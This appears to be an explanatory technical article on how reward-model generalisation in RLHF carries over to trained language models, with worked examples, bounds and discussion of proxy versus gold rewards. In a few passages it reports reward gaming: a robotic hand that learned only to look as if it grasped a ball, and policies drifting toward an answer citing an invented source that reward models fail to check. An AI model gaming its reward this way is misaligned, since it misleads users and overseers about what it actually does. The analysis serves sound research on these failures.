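# How a Reward Model's Generalisation Carries Over to the Language Model Trained on It

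## How does a reward model's score come to shape what a language model says?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact or humour. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The method became known for its use on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to text, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe in *RLHF Deciphered*.

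Language models are trained with a reward model because people can't score responses fast enough. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small training run in which a language model with 4 billion parameters wrote about 61,000 responses in roughly three hours, and each one needed a score. Nearly everything the language model learns at this stage therefore comes from scores on responses that no person has read. The reward model's generalisation is how well its scores hold for prompts and responses outside its training data. A reward model that generalises well yields a good language model under some conditions but not others, and the same is true of whether two similar reward models yield similar language models.

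Learned reward models are no longer the only source of reward in training. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers can skip the reward model and reward correct results directly, a practice known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, a language model can judge each response against a written list of criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Developers still use reward models, mostly for tasks without an answer key. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the reward model in the last of eight stages because a learned score is easier to game than a unit test, and they wanted to limit how long the language model trained on it.

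Yin and colleagues tested whether checkable rewards could also replace a reward model in training for conversation. When rewarded only for correct answers, their 4-billion-parameter model won at most 35% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. When trained with a reward model on chat prompts, it won 61% and scored nearly as well on a standard mathematics test as it did when rewarded only for correct answers.

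### One comparison becomes a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of 21 language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and a current source is worth checking. The user prefers the second answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form one training example.

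The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers take a pretrained one, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number, written $r(x, y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. To connect that number with human choices they need an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

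$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 3 and the Zuma answer 2. The gap is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

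$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the answer the person chose 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the push is 0.27 when the order is right and 0.73 when it is wrong. Comparisons that the reward model already gets right by a wide margin barely change it.

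These formulas depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to the president question would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. Raw scores therefore have no meaningful zero, and reading them as marks out of ten can be misleading. When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public datasets, the responses that people had preferred in one dataset averaged −4.2, while the responses that people had rejected in another averaged 12.1. This does not mean the rejected responses were better, and Chang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets.

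The constant is still harmless when the language model trains on the scores, because it raises the average score of every possible language model by the same amount and so doesn't change which one is best. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, show that this holds for a whole family of training objectives. Multiplying the scores, however, does change the predictions. For example, doubling them all raises the predicted 73% to 88%.

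### The score changes the probabilities

For this step it helps to think of the language model as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi$ over possible responses to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a model that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations. Training then aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

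The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. If a policy stopped giving responses that made up half of the reference policy's probability, and doubled the probability of the rest, its KL divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so a smaller β lets the scores move the policy further from the reference policy.

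In the objective's exact solution, a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of its score divided by β. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β. Some teams drop the KL penalty, as Yin and colleagues did, and rely on small steps and short training to keep the policy near its starting point.

Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real language model, because there are too many possible responses. Developers approximate it with policy-gradient methods. The policy generates some responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser raises the probability of those that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

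PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network to predict the score, then updates the language model using the difference between the predicted and actual scores. It also removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, which was 20% in the runs of Yin and colleagues. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) doesn't use the extra network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the average score of the others.

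GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also compares each answer's score with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's average from each score and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. If the policy writes four answers to the president question and they score 1, 2, 2 and 5, GRPO converts the scores to −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67, and training makes the fourth answer more likely. Adding 100 to all four scores would change nothing, and under GRPO neither would doubling them.

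Best-of-n uses the same scores without any training. It draws n responses from a policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Only the ranking matters, so the size of the top response's lead makes no difference. The distribution of responses moves further from the original policy as n grows, but slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence between the two as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 and about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

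After training, a person or another model judges the policy's responses. Chang and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to compare their policy's responses with those of an early GPT-4. On creative-writing prompts, their policy's win rate rose from 39% to 53% over the reward-model stage.

### Where quality can be lost

Problems can start with the comparisons used to train the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one hidden score explains everyone's choices, but the 1,500 participants in the PRISM dataset come from 75 countries and surely don't share a single score. A reward model fitted to all of them learns an average, which Chaudhari and colleagues point out may match no one's preferences.

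The reward model then has to extrapolate, because any set of human comparisons covers only a tiny share of the possible responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁵ responses that are just ten tokens long. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that many different reward functions fit the same data perfectly and that almost all of them are wrong elsewhere. This is right as a count of functions, but it overstates the problem, since most of the possible responses are gibberish that no policy would write, and training a pretrained network does not select among these functions at random.

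Still, reward models go wrong on ordinary requests. When Chang and colleagues trained a language model on prompts with broad and complex instructions, their reward model could not score the responses consistently. The language model's reward rose slowly while it got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

Training on the objective passes such errors on to the language model. It raises the probability of a response with an undeserved high score just as it would if the score were deserved, and the KL penalty limits both increases. Liu and colleagues therefore regard accuracy on held-out comparisons as insufficient, because the scores must also be right for the responses the policy reaches during optimisation. The optimiser may also never reach the policy that the objective favours. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that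 training is very slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them all correctly.

Quality can also fail to show up in the final evaluation, because the judges may not share the preferences of the people who made the original comparisons. The judge is often a language model. Yin and colleagues, for example, used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as their main judge of conversation. A policy could please the original annotators and still lose under such a judge.

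### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on, usually the reward model's. It stands in for the gold reward, the standard by which the responses are finally judged. For a deployed product, the gold reward should be people's considered opinion, but experimenters very often use a second, larger reward model instead.

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for later experiments by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and measured the gold score throughout. The gold score first rose and later fell as optimisation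 continued, an effect known as overoptimisation.

Doing the same with people would have been expensive, because estimating a single preference rate takes many labels, the effects are small, and a curve needs measurements at many points.

Labels from a gold model have none of the disagreement or carelessness found in human labels. The gold model also gives each response a single score, so Bradley–Terry's awkward assumption that everyone shares one hidden score holds automatically. The proxy and gold models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues concede that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate with one another. The experiment cannot reveal a blind spot that the proxy and gold models share, so it probably makes the proxies look better than they are.

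What people pick can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold reward model fitted to those people's choices would have scored that behaviour highly. Experiments that use gold reward models are therefore good evidence about how a proxy's errors grow under optimisation, but weaker evidence about how pleased people would be with the result.

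### What it means for two reward models to be similar

People call two reward models similar on at least four different grounds, and much confusion comes from proving a result for one and applying it to another. Each comparison makes sense only after removing the harmless constant added to all of a prompt's scores.

In the strictest sense, two models are close if their scores differ by at most some small ε for every prompt and response. The gap between any two responses' scores then differs by at most 2ε between the models, so the models can rank the two responses differently only where the gap is small. This assumption is convenient for proving theorems, but nobody can check it by testing because there are 10⁴⁵ short responses.

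To measure how close two reward models are on average, one can draw prompts and responses from some distribution, score them with both models, and average the differences. The result depends heavily on the distribution, because the two models could agree almost perfectly on the reference policy's responses but differ greatly on the responses a trained policy writes.

Benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which a reward model scores the better response higher. Two reward models that are each right 80% of the time can still disagree on up to 40% of comparisons if they make their errors on different ones. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, as Razin and colleagues stress. If one model scores three responses 0, 1 and 2 and another scores them 0, 0.1 and 5, their accuracy is identical. Best-of-n would select the same response with either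 model, but a policy-gradient method would train the language model differently because its updates depend on the size of the gaps.

Finally, two reward models may have the same training data, but this doesn't guarantee anything about their scores on new responses. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Yin and colleagues compared, for example, were trained on the same preference data but built on different pretrained language models.

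Closeness on every response implies closeness on average, whatever the distribution. None of the other implications holds in general.

Two policies are similar if they give nearly the same probabilities to the same responses, and similarly good if their responses earn about the same gold reward on average. Policies that are similar enough will also be about equally good, but policies can be equally good without being similar. For example, when asked about the South African president, one policy might reply with just a name and another with a careful paragraph, and the judges might like both equally well. Training on two reward models that score factual accuracy similarly but length differently could easily produce such a pair.

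## If two reward models nearly agree, how far apart can their language models be?

Two reward models that give every response almost the same score have nearly the same optimal policy if the KL penalty is strong enough. When the penalty is weak, the two optimal policies can answer quite differently, but they still score almost equally well under either reward model. Both results follow from a short piece of algebra on the training objective. That algebra doesn't involve the gold reward, so two policies with similar scores may still differ in how good they really are.

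### The policy that a reward model favours

Take a single prompt, and write $G(\pi)$ for the value of the training objective:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

The right-hand form just rewrites the score $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and merges the two logarithms. The numerators inside the logarithm don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a proper distribution:

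$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$G(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

The same line also prices every other policy. The amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable value of the objective, its regularised loss, is

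$$G(\pi^*) - G(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, prove this identity and trace it to a more general result by O'Donoghue (2022). Multiplying a policy's distance from the optimum by β gives how far it falls short of the best achievable value of the objective. At β = 0.1, for example, a policy half a nat from the optimum scores 0.05 points lower.

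For example, suppose a language model has only three possible answers to the question about the South African president. The reference policy gives "Jacob Zuma" with probability 0.5, the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" with probability 0.3, and a careful answer that adds a caveat and a source with probability 0.2. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which turn the reference probabilities into 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives a policy of about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

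Suppose another reward model scores the same answers 0.2, 1 and 1.8. Its optimal policy is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.46). The careful answer is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin. This pair of reward models is example A.

### From a gap in scores to a gap in probabilities

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two score functions, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ their optimal policies, and $d(y) = r_1(y) - r_2(y)$ the difference between their scores. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the optimal policy, so only the variation in $d$ between responses matters. Let ω be the largest value of $d$ minus the smallest, over all responses to the prompt. In example A, the differences are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so ω is 0.4. If two models' scores never differ by more than ε in either direction, ω is at most 2ε.

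Dividing one closed-form policy by the other makes the reference policy drop out:

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_2(y)} = \frac{d(y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{Z_1}{Z_2}$$

The ratio $Z_1/Z_2$ equals the average of $e^{d/\beta}$ over the responses of $\pi_2$. An average lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged, so $\log(Z_1/Z_2)$ lies between the smallest and largest values of $d/\beta$. The log-probability ratio is a difference between two numbers in an interval of width ω/β, so its size can't exceed ω/β. Switching reward models therefore multiplies or divides the probability of any response by at most $e^{\omega/\beta}$. In example A this limit is 1.49, and the largest actual change, to the probability of the Zuma answer, is a factor of 1.29.

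Getting from single responses to the KL divergence takes Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities that can't stray outside a fixed interval. If $L$ always lies in an interval of width $w$, then

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L}\big] \le \mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{w^2}{8}$$

Let $L$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_1(y)/\pi_2(y))$, with the response $y$ drawn from $\pi_2$. Its values span an interval of width ω/β. The average of $e^L$ under $\pi_2$ is the sum of $\pi_2(y) \cdot \pi_1(y)/\pi_2(y)$, which is just the sum of $\pi_1(y)$, or 1, so the left-hand side is zero. The average of $L$ is minus the KL divergence. Rearranging gives

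$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1) \le \frac{\omega^2}{8\beta^2}$$

and swapping the two policies gives the same bound in the other direction.

The lemma uses the width of the interval. If we knew only that each log-ratio lies between −ω/β and ω/β, we would have to use a width of 2ω/β, and the bound would be four times as large. The same issue arises in differential privacy, which studies how much an algorithm's output reveals about any one person's data. One of its basic tools, the exponential mechanism, picks an output with probability proportional to the exponential of a score, so a small change in the data shifts the scores and the probabilities just as a change of reward model does here. David Durfee and Ryan Rogers introduced the idea of bounding the width in *Practical Differentially Private Top-$k$ Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019).

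Later work in that field also shows how much slack the bound contains. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, derive the exact worst case. With $s = \omega/\beta$, the largest possible KL divergence is

$$\frac{s}{e^{s} - 1} + \log\frac{e^{s} - 1}{s} - 1$$

For small $s$ this is very close to the simple bound, $s^2/8$. At $s = 0.4$, as in example A, both are 0.020 nats. At $s = 2$ the exact value is 0.47 and the simple bound is 0.50. At $s = 10$ the exact value is 6.7 and the simple bound is 12.5, because the exact value eventually grows in proportion to $s$ rather than $s^2$. The simple bound is a good guide when β is at least about half of ω, but it is too high when β is much smaller.

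KL divergence is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. A total variation distance of 0.1 means that no property of a response, such as being correct, polite or longer than a page, can be more than 10 percentage points commoner under one policy than the other. Pinsker's inequality caps this distance at the square root of half the KL divergence, which gives

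$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_1, \pi_2) \le \frac{\omega}{4\beta}$$

In example A the bound is 0.1 and the actual distance is 0.07.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) derives the same bound in a different way, for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every choice equal probability. If scores differ by at most ε in either direction, both results cap the total variation distance at ε/(2β). Xu's general version treats each token as a separate decision and divides the bound by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight on each later reward relative to the one before. That bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, the usual setting for language models. Treating the whole response as one choice, as this section does, avoids the problem.

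### Why the loss is quadratic in the error

Suppose that developers train on $r_2$ although $r_1$ is the reward they actually want. By the identity, their regularised loss is β times the KL divergence of $\pi_2$ from $\pi_1$, and the KL bound turns this into

$$G_1(\pi_1) - G_1(\pi_2) \le \frac{\omega^2}{8\beta}$$

Halving the disagreement between the reward models therefore cuts the worst possible loss to a quarter. An error in the scores moves the policy away from the optimum by an amount proportional to ω/β. Because the objective is flat at its maximum, a small move lowers it roughly in proportion to the square of its size.

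Older theory missed this. As Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) recount in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, earlier analyses started from an inequality that in the present notation is

$$G_1(\pi_1) - G_1(\pi_2) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[d] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[d]$$

It holds because $\pi_2$ is the best policy for $r_2$, so $\pi_1$ can beat it under $r_1$ only through the error, meaning the difference between the two score functions. The earlier analyses bounded the average error under each policy separately, using the error's typical size, and got a loss proportional to the error. But one average is subtracted from the other, so they almost cancel when the two policies are almost the same. The result is at most ω times the total variation distance, and therefore at most ω²/(4β), which is quadratic in ω and only twice the sharper bound.

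Zhao and colleagues replace the worst-case ω with an average. They show that the regularised loss is at most the average squared error divided by β, where the average is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some blend of the two score functions. For small errors, the loss is close to the variance of $d$ under the policy, divided by 2β. In example A this gives about 0.012, and the exact loss is 0.0125. The averaged version is more useful for language models because a single string of gibberish that the two reward models score very differently can make ω enormous, even if neither policy would ever write it. Rare errors can still do harm, though, because a reward model that overrates a rare response can make it common. Because the loss depends on the error quadratically, it also shrinks faster with more preference data than older theory predicted.

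Wu and colleagues prove a squared-error bound for a family of penalties that includes KL divergence. The bound has an extra constant that depends on the penalty and equals 1 for KL. Their proof covers penalties that give the optimal policy an explicit formula, which excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence.

The quadratic bound applies to the regularised objective, but people who judge a language model's responses don't subtract a KL penalty. By $r_1$'s scores alone, the average response in example A is worth 1.35 under $\pi_1$ and 1.23 under $\pi_2$. This gap of 0.12 is about ten times the regularised loss. The regularised loss is smaller because $\pi_2$ has moved only 0.21 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.32 for $\pi_1$, so its smaller penalty offsets most of the gap. Halving $r_2$'s errors, to give scores of 0.1, 1 and 1.9, would cut the regularised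 loss to roughly a quarter, from 0.0125 to 0.0030, but would only halve the gap in average score, from 0.12 to 0.06.

Training on $r_2$ with β = 0.8 would close this gap by giving exactly $\pi_1$, because the scores 0.2, 1 and 1.8 are the scores 0, 1 and 2 multiplied by 0.8, plus a constant. The policy trained on $r_2$ has a lower average score only because it has moved less far from its starting point. In general, the gap in average score is proportional to the error when errors are small. It can't exceed the total variation distance times $R$, the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it is at most $R\,\omega/(4\beta)$.

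### Different answers that score almost the same

Example B uses the same reference policy and three answers but lowers β to 0.1. One reward model scores Zuma 0, the bare name 1.9 and the careful answer 2.0. The other scores them 0, 2.0 and 1.9. Both score the Zuma answer far below the other two, which they score about equally, and they differ only in which of those two they score slightly higher. Here ω is 0.2, half its value in example A.

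The policies differ much more than the reward models do. The policy trained on $r_1$ gives the careful answer 64% of the time and the bare name 36%, compared with 20% and 80% for the policy trained on $r_2$. Both give the Zuma answer about three times in a billion. A user who asked the question a few times would notice the difference. With β at 0.1, changing the difference between two answers' scores by 0.2 points multiplies the odds between them by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

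The two policies aren't similar, but each reward model gives them similar average scores. Under $r_1$, responses average 1.964 for $\pi_1$ and 1.920 for $\pi_2$, a gap of about 0.045. The reference policy averages 0.97, so training on the other reward model still achieves about 95% of the improvement in $r_1$'s score.

| | Example A: actual | Example A: bound | Example B: actual | Example B: bound |
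|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest log-probability ratio | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence (larger direction) | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Total variation distance | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Regularised loss by $r_1$ | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Gap in average score by $r_1$ | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 1.00 |

Example B is close to the worst case for its ω and β on every measure of behaviour. Only the bound on the average score is far too loose, because it allows for probability moving between the best and worst answers. In example B, probability moves only between two answers that score almost the same. This tends to happen when β is small, because the policies then give almost no probability to answers that score clearly lower.

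The regularised loss is also at most ω, whatever the value of β, because the averages of $d$ under the two policies can't differ by more than ω. This bound is tighter than the quadratic one when β is below ω/8. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. If we take the highest-scoring response under each reward model from the same n responses, $r_2$'s top response scores at most ω below $r_1$'s when both are scored by $r_1$. Otherwise the gap between those two responses would differ by more than ω between the two reward models.

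Behaviour can still differ greatly. As β shrinks to zero in example B, one policy ends up always giving the careful answer and the other always giving the bare name. Xu proves more generally that, without a KL penalty, a small change in the rewards changes the best achievable value only slightly, but where two or more choices tie for the best, an arbitrarily small change can make the policy jump from one to another. A KL penalty removes the jump. If both Ramaphosa answers scored exactly 2, the optimal policy would keep the reference policy's 3-to-2 preference for the bare name at any β. But the policy can still change sharply as the rewards move away from the tie, as example B shows.

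Xu argues that this explains some abrupt changes in real language models. If a reward checks only whether an answer is correct, all correct answers tie, so a small bonus for a certain format or a small penalty for length can abruptly change the style. This is plausible for rewards that are either 0 or 1, where ties are common. Reward models give continuous scores that rarely tie exactly, so near-ties like the one in example B are more relevant to them, and how much those near-ties matter depends on the size of β.

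Developers can use very small values of β. In their main comparison, Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For two reward models on that scale, the bound on total variation would be informative only if ω were below 0.004. Two learned reward models are unlikely to agree that closely, so at such settings the theory gives almost no information about whether two policies will behave alike. It still guarantees that each optimal policy has a regularised loss of at most ω under the other reward model's scores.

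Real training runs also stop well short of the optimum. At β = 0.001 the closed-form policy multiplies the odds of every correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so it would solve almost any problem that the reference policy had any chance of solving. The policies that Tang and colleagues trained improved on the reference by only 4% to 7% on the test problems. How far apart two real policies end up therefore probably depends on training length and step size as well as on β. The identity holds for every policy, including unfinished ones, so at β = 0.001 a policy whose regularised loss is only 0.01 would be 10 nats from the optimum. Two runs on the same reward model could both come that close to the best achievable value and still produce very different policies.

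### When both reward models are wrong

So far, we have compared the policies by the scores of one of the reward models. Now suppose that the source in the careful answer doesn't exist. Neither reward model checks sources, so in example B they still score the answer 2.0 and 1.9. Human judges look up the source, and their gold rewards are 2 for the bare name and 0 for both the Zuma answer and the careful answer.

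The policy trained on $r_1$ now has an average gold reward of 0.71, and the one trained on $r_2$ has 1.61, more than twice as much. Yet the reward models never differ by more than 0.1 on any answer, and each scores the two policies almost equally. Which policy the developers get depends on a difference of a tenth of a point that is unrelated to what the judges care about.

Xu's analysis describes the general pattern. If the training reward omits something people want, such as following the requested format or reasoning honestly, and scores several responses equally, a policy can be optimal for that reward but worse than it could be under the full one. Two reward models with the same omission will agree closely on these responses, so comparing the two models won't reveal the problem.

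Two reward models can also agree perfectly and still both produce a bad language model. Suppose both score the three answers exactly 0, 1 and 2, with β still at 0.1. Then ω is zero, and the two optimal policies are identical. Both give the answer with the invented source more than 99.9% of the time, so their average gold reward is almost zero. The reference policy gave the bare name 30% of the time and had an average gold reward of 0.6, so training with either reward model makes the language model worse.

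The same mathematics gives a guarantee about real quality if the gold reward replaces one of the reward models. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, comparing the optimal policy for the true reward with the optimal policy for the proxy. If the gap between each of two proxies and the gold reward varies by at most $\omega_g$ across responses, both proxies' optimal policies have a regularised loss of at most $\omega_g^2/(8\beta)$ by the gold reward, so they can't differ in quality by more than that. Two proxies that are each close to the gold reward must also be close to each other, but two proxies can be close to each other and far from the gold reward, because errors they share cancel in the difference between them. In example B with the invented source, the reward models are within 0.2 of each other by the measure ω, while their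 distances from the gold reward are 2.1 and 1.9.

A large β also protects against shared errors, because it keeps the two policies close together. If gold rewards span a range of $R_g$, the average gold rewards of the two policies differ by at most $R_g\,\omega/(4\beta)$, whatever mistakes the reward models have in common. In example B, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers this bound from 1.0 to 0.1 and the actual gap from 0.89 to 0.09. But both policies also stay closer to the reference policy and keep more of its faults. At β = 1, each still gives about one user in eight the answer that the president is Jacob Zuma.

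## Does a reward model that generalises well yield a language model that does?

In theory it does, if the reward model becomes accurate on every possible response and the optimiser finds the best policy for its scores. Theorems published between 2024 and 2026 establish versions of this, and some include estimates of how much data is needed. The theorems rely on strong assumptions, and they don't easily extend to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy without a separate reward model.

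### The convergence theorem

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat RLHF as a kind of autoencoder, a system that compresses information and then reconstructs it. Training the reward model encodes human preferences as scores, and training the policy decodes the scores into behaviour. If both steps preserve those preferences, the policy should respond as people want it to.

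To make this precise, Qiu and colleagues imagine an ideal person whose answers perfectly reflect collective preferences. This person gives response $y$ with probability $p_H(y)$, which defines a human reward $r_H$:

$$p_H(y) = \frac{e^{\beta r_H(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\beta r_H(y')}}$$

If β is 1, a response worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Annotators' judgements noisily measure the differences in $r_H$ between responses, and the reward model $r_{RM}$ estimates those differences from a dataset $D$ of comparisons.

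The theorem requires the reward model's uncertainty to vanish as the dataset grows:

$$\lim_{|D| \to \infty}\; \sup_{y_1, y_2} \mathrm{Var}\big[r_{RM}(y_1) \mid r_{RM}(y_2)\big] = 0$$

The variance measures how uncertain one response's score remains when another's is known. The supremum is the largest value over all pairs of responses, so a single pair that stays uncertain breaks the condition. The theorem also requires the policy to exactly maximise its average score plus an entropy bonus with weight β. Under these conditions, differences between the reward model's scores converge to the human differences, and the policy converges to $p_H$.

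The proof starts with the difference between two scores, $\Delta = r_{RM}(y_1) - r_{RM}(y_2)$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean:

$$P\big(|\Delta - \mathbb{E}\Delta| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Under the theory's independence assumptions, the variance of Δ is the average of the conditional variance above, so it goes to zero and Δ converges to its mean. The proof assumes that this mean is the true human difference. It then substitutes the scores into the closed-form policy and shows that small errors in the scores cause only small errors in the probabilities.

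The bound for that last step is extremely loose because it contains the factor $e^{2M/\beta}$, where $M$ is the largest score in absolute value. Suppose three answers score 0, 1.9 and 2, β is 0.1, and the reward model is accurate to within ε = 0.001. The bound then allows an error of more than 3 million in an answer's probability, although no probability can exceed 1. The theorem doesn't depend on a good rate, but the width argument for two nearby reward models gives a better one. It caps the total variation distance at ε/(2β), which is 0.005 here.

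The theorem as printed also contains a slip. The definition of $p_H$ uses $e^{\beta r}$, but the policy that maximises the stated objective is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The two agree only when β is 1. Otherwise, a perfect reward model leads to a policy proportional to $p_H$ raised to the power $1/\beta^2$. If the ideal person chose one of two answers 60% of the time, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would give that answer almost always, and a policy trained with β = 2 would give it about 53% of the time.

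The proof in the appendix repairs the theorem by using $e^{r/\beta}$ for both distributions. But the theorem still holds only if the weight on entropy matches the scale that connects human rewards to human behaviour. For scores fitted with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the matching weight is 1. Developers usually choose a much smaller weight because they want higher scores. Qiu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02 in their experiments.

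### What the theorem takes for granted

A reward model can have low variance and still be inaccurate. If it overrated the Zuma answer by 5 points whatever data it was trained on, it would have no variance. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the reward model is approximately unbiased. That is reasonable if annotators' choices follow the assumed noise model and reflect a single underlying reward. If annotators want different things, or reliably pick longer answers that they wouldn't endorse on reflection, more data reduces the reward model's variance without correcting its bias.

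Accuracy on every response is even harder to achieve. Qiu and colleagues study this requirement using a network in which each point is a response. Two responses are linked if an annotator compared them or if pretraining already makes the model treat them as related. Following a chain of links makes it possible to compare responses that no annotator compared. In their example, a person prefers the claim that Python is the best programming language to the same claim about Java by 10 points, and the Java claim to the same claim about C by 5 points, so the Python claim should beat the C claim by about 15. Each link adds variance, and the uncertainty about how two responses compare is the variance of the chain between them that has the least. The theory assumes that a trained reward model draws these inferences about as well as an ideal reasoner would.

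The bounds from this network can shrink very slowly. In one case that Qiu and colleagues analyse, uncertainty is only guaranteed to fall in inverse proportion to a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size. If that power is 1, halving the bound requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 20,000 to 400 million.

These bounds also cover only the average uncertainty over pairs of responses, whereas the convergence theorem requires a bound on the maximum. In a finite set of responses, the maximum can exceed the average by a factor as large as the number of pairs, which is about 10⁹⁰ for responses ten tokens long. A bound on the average therefore gives almost no protection against a few badly misjudged responses.

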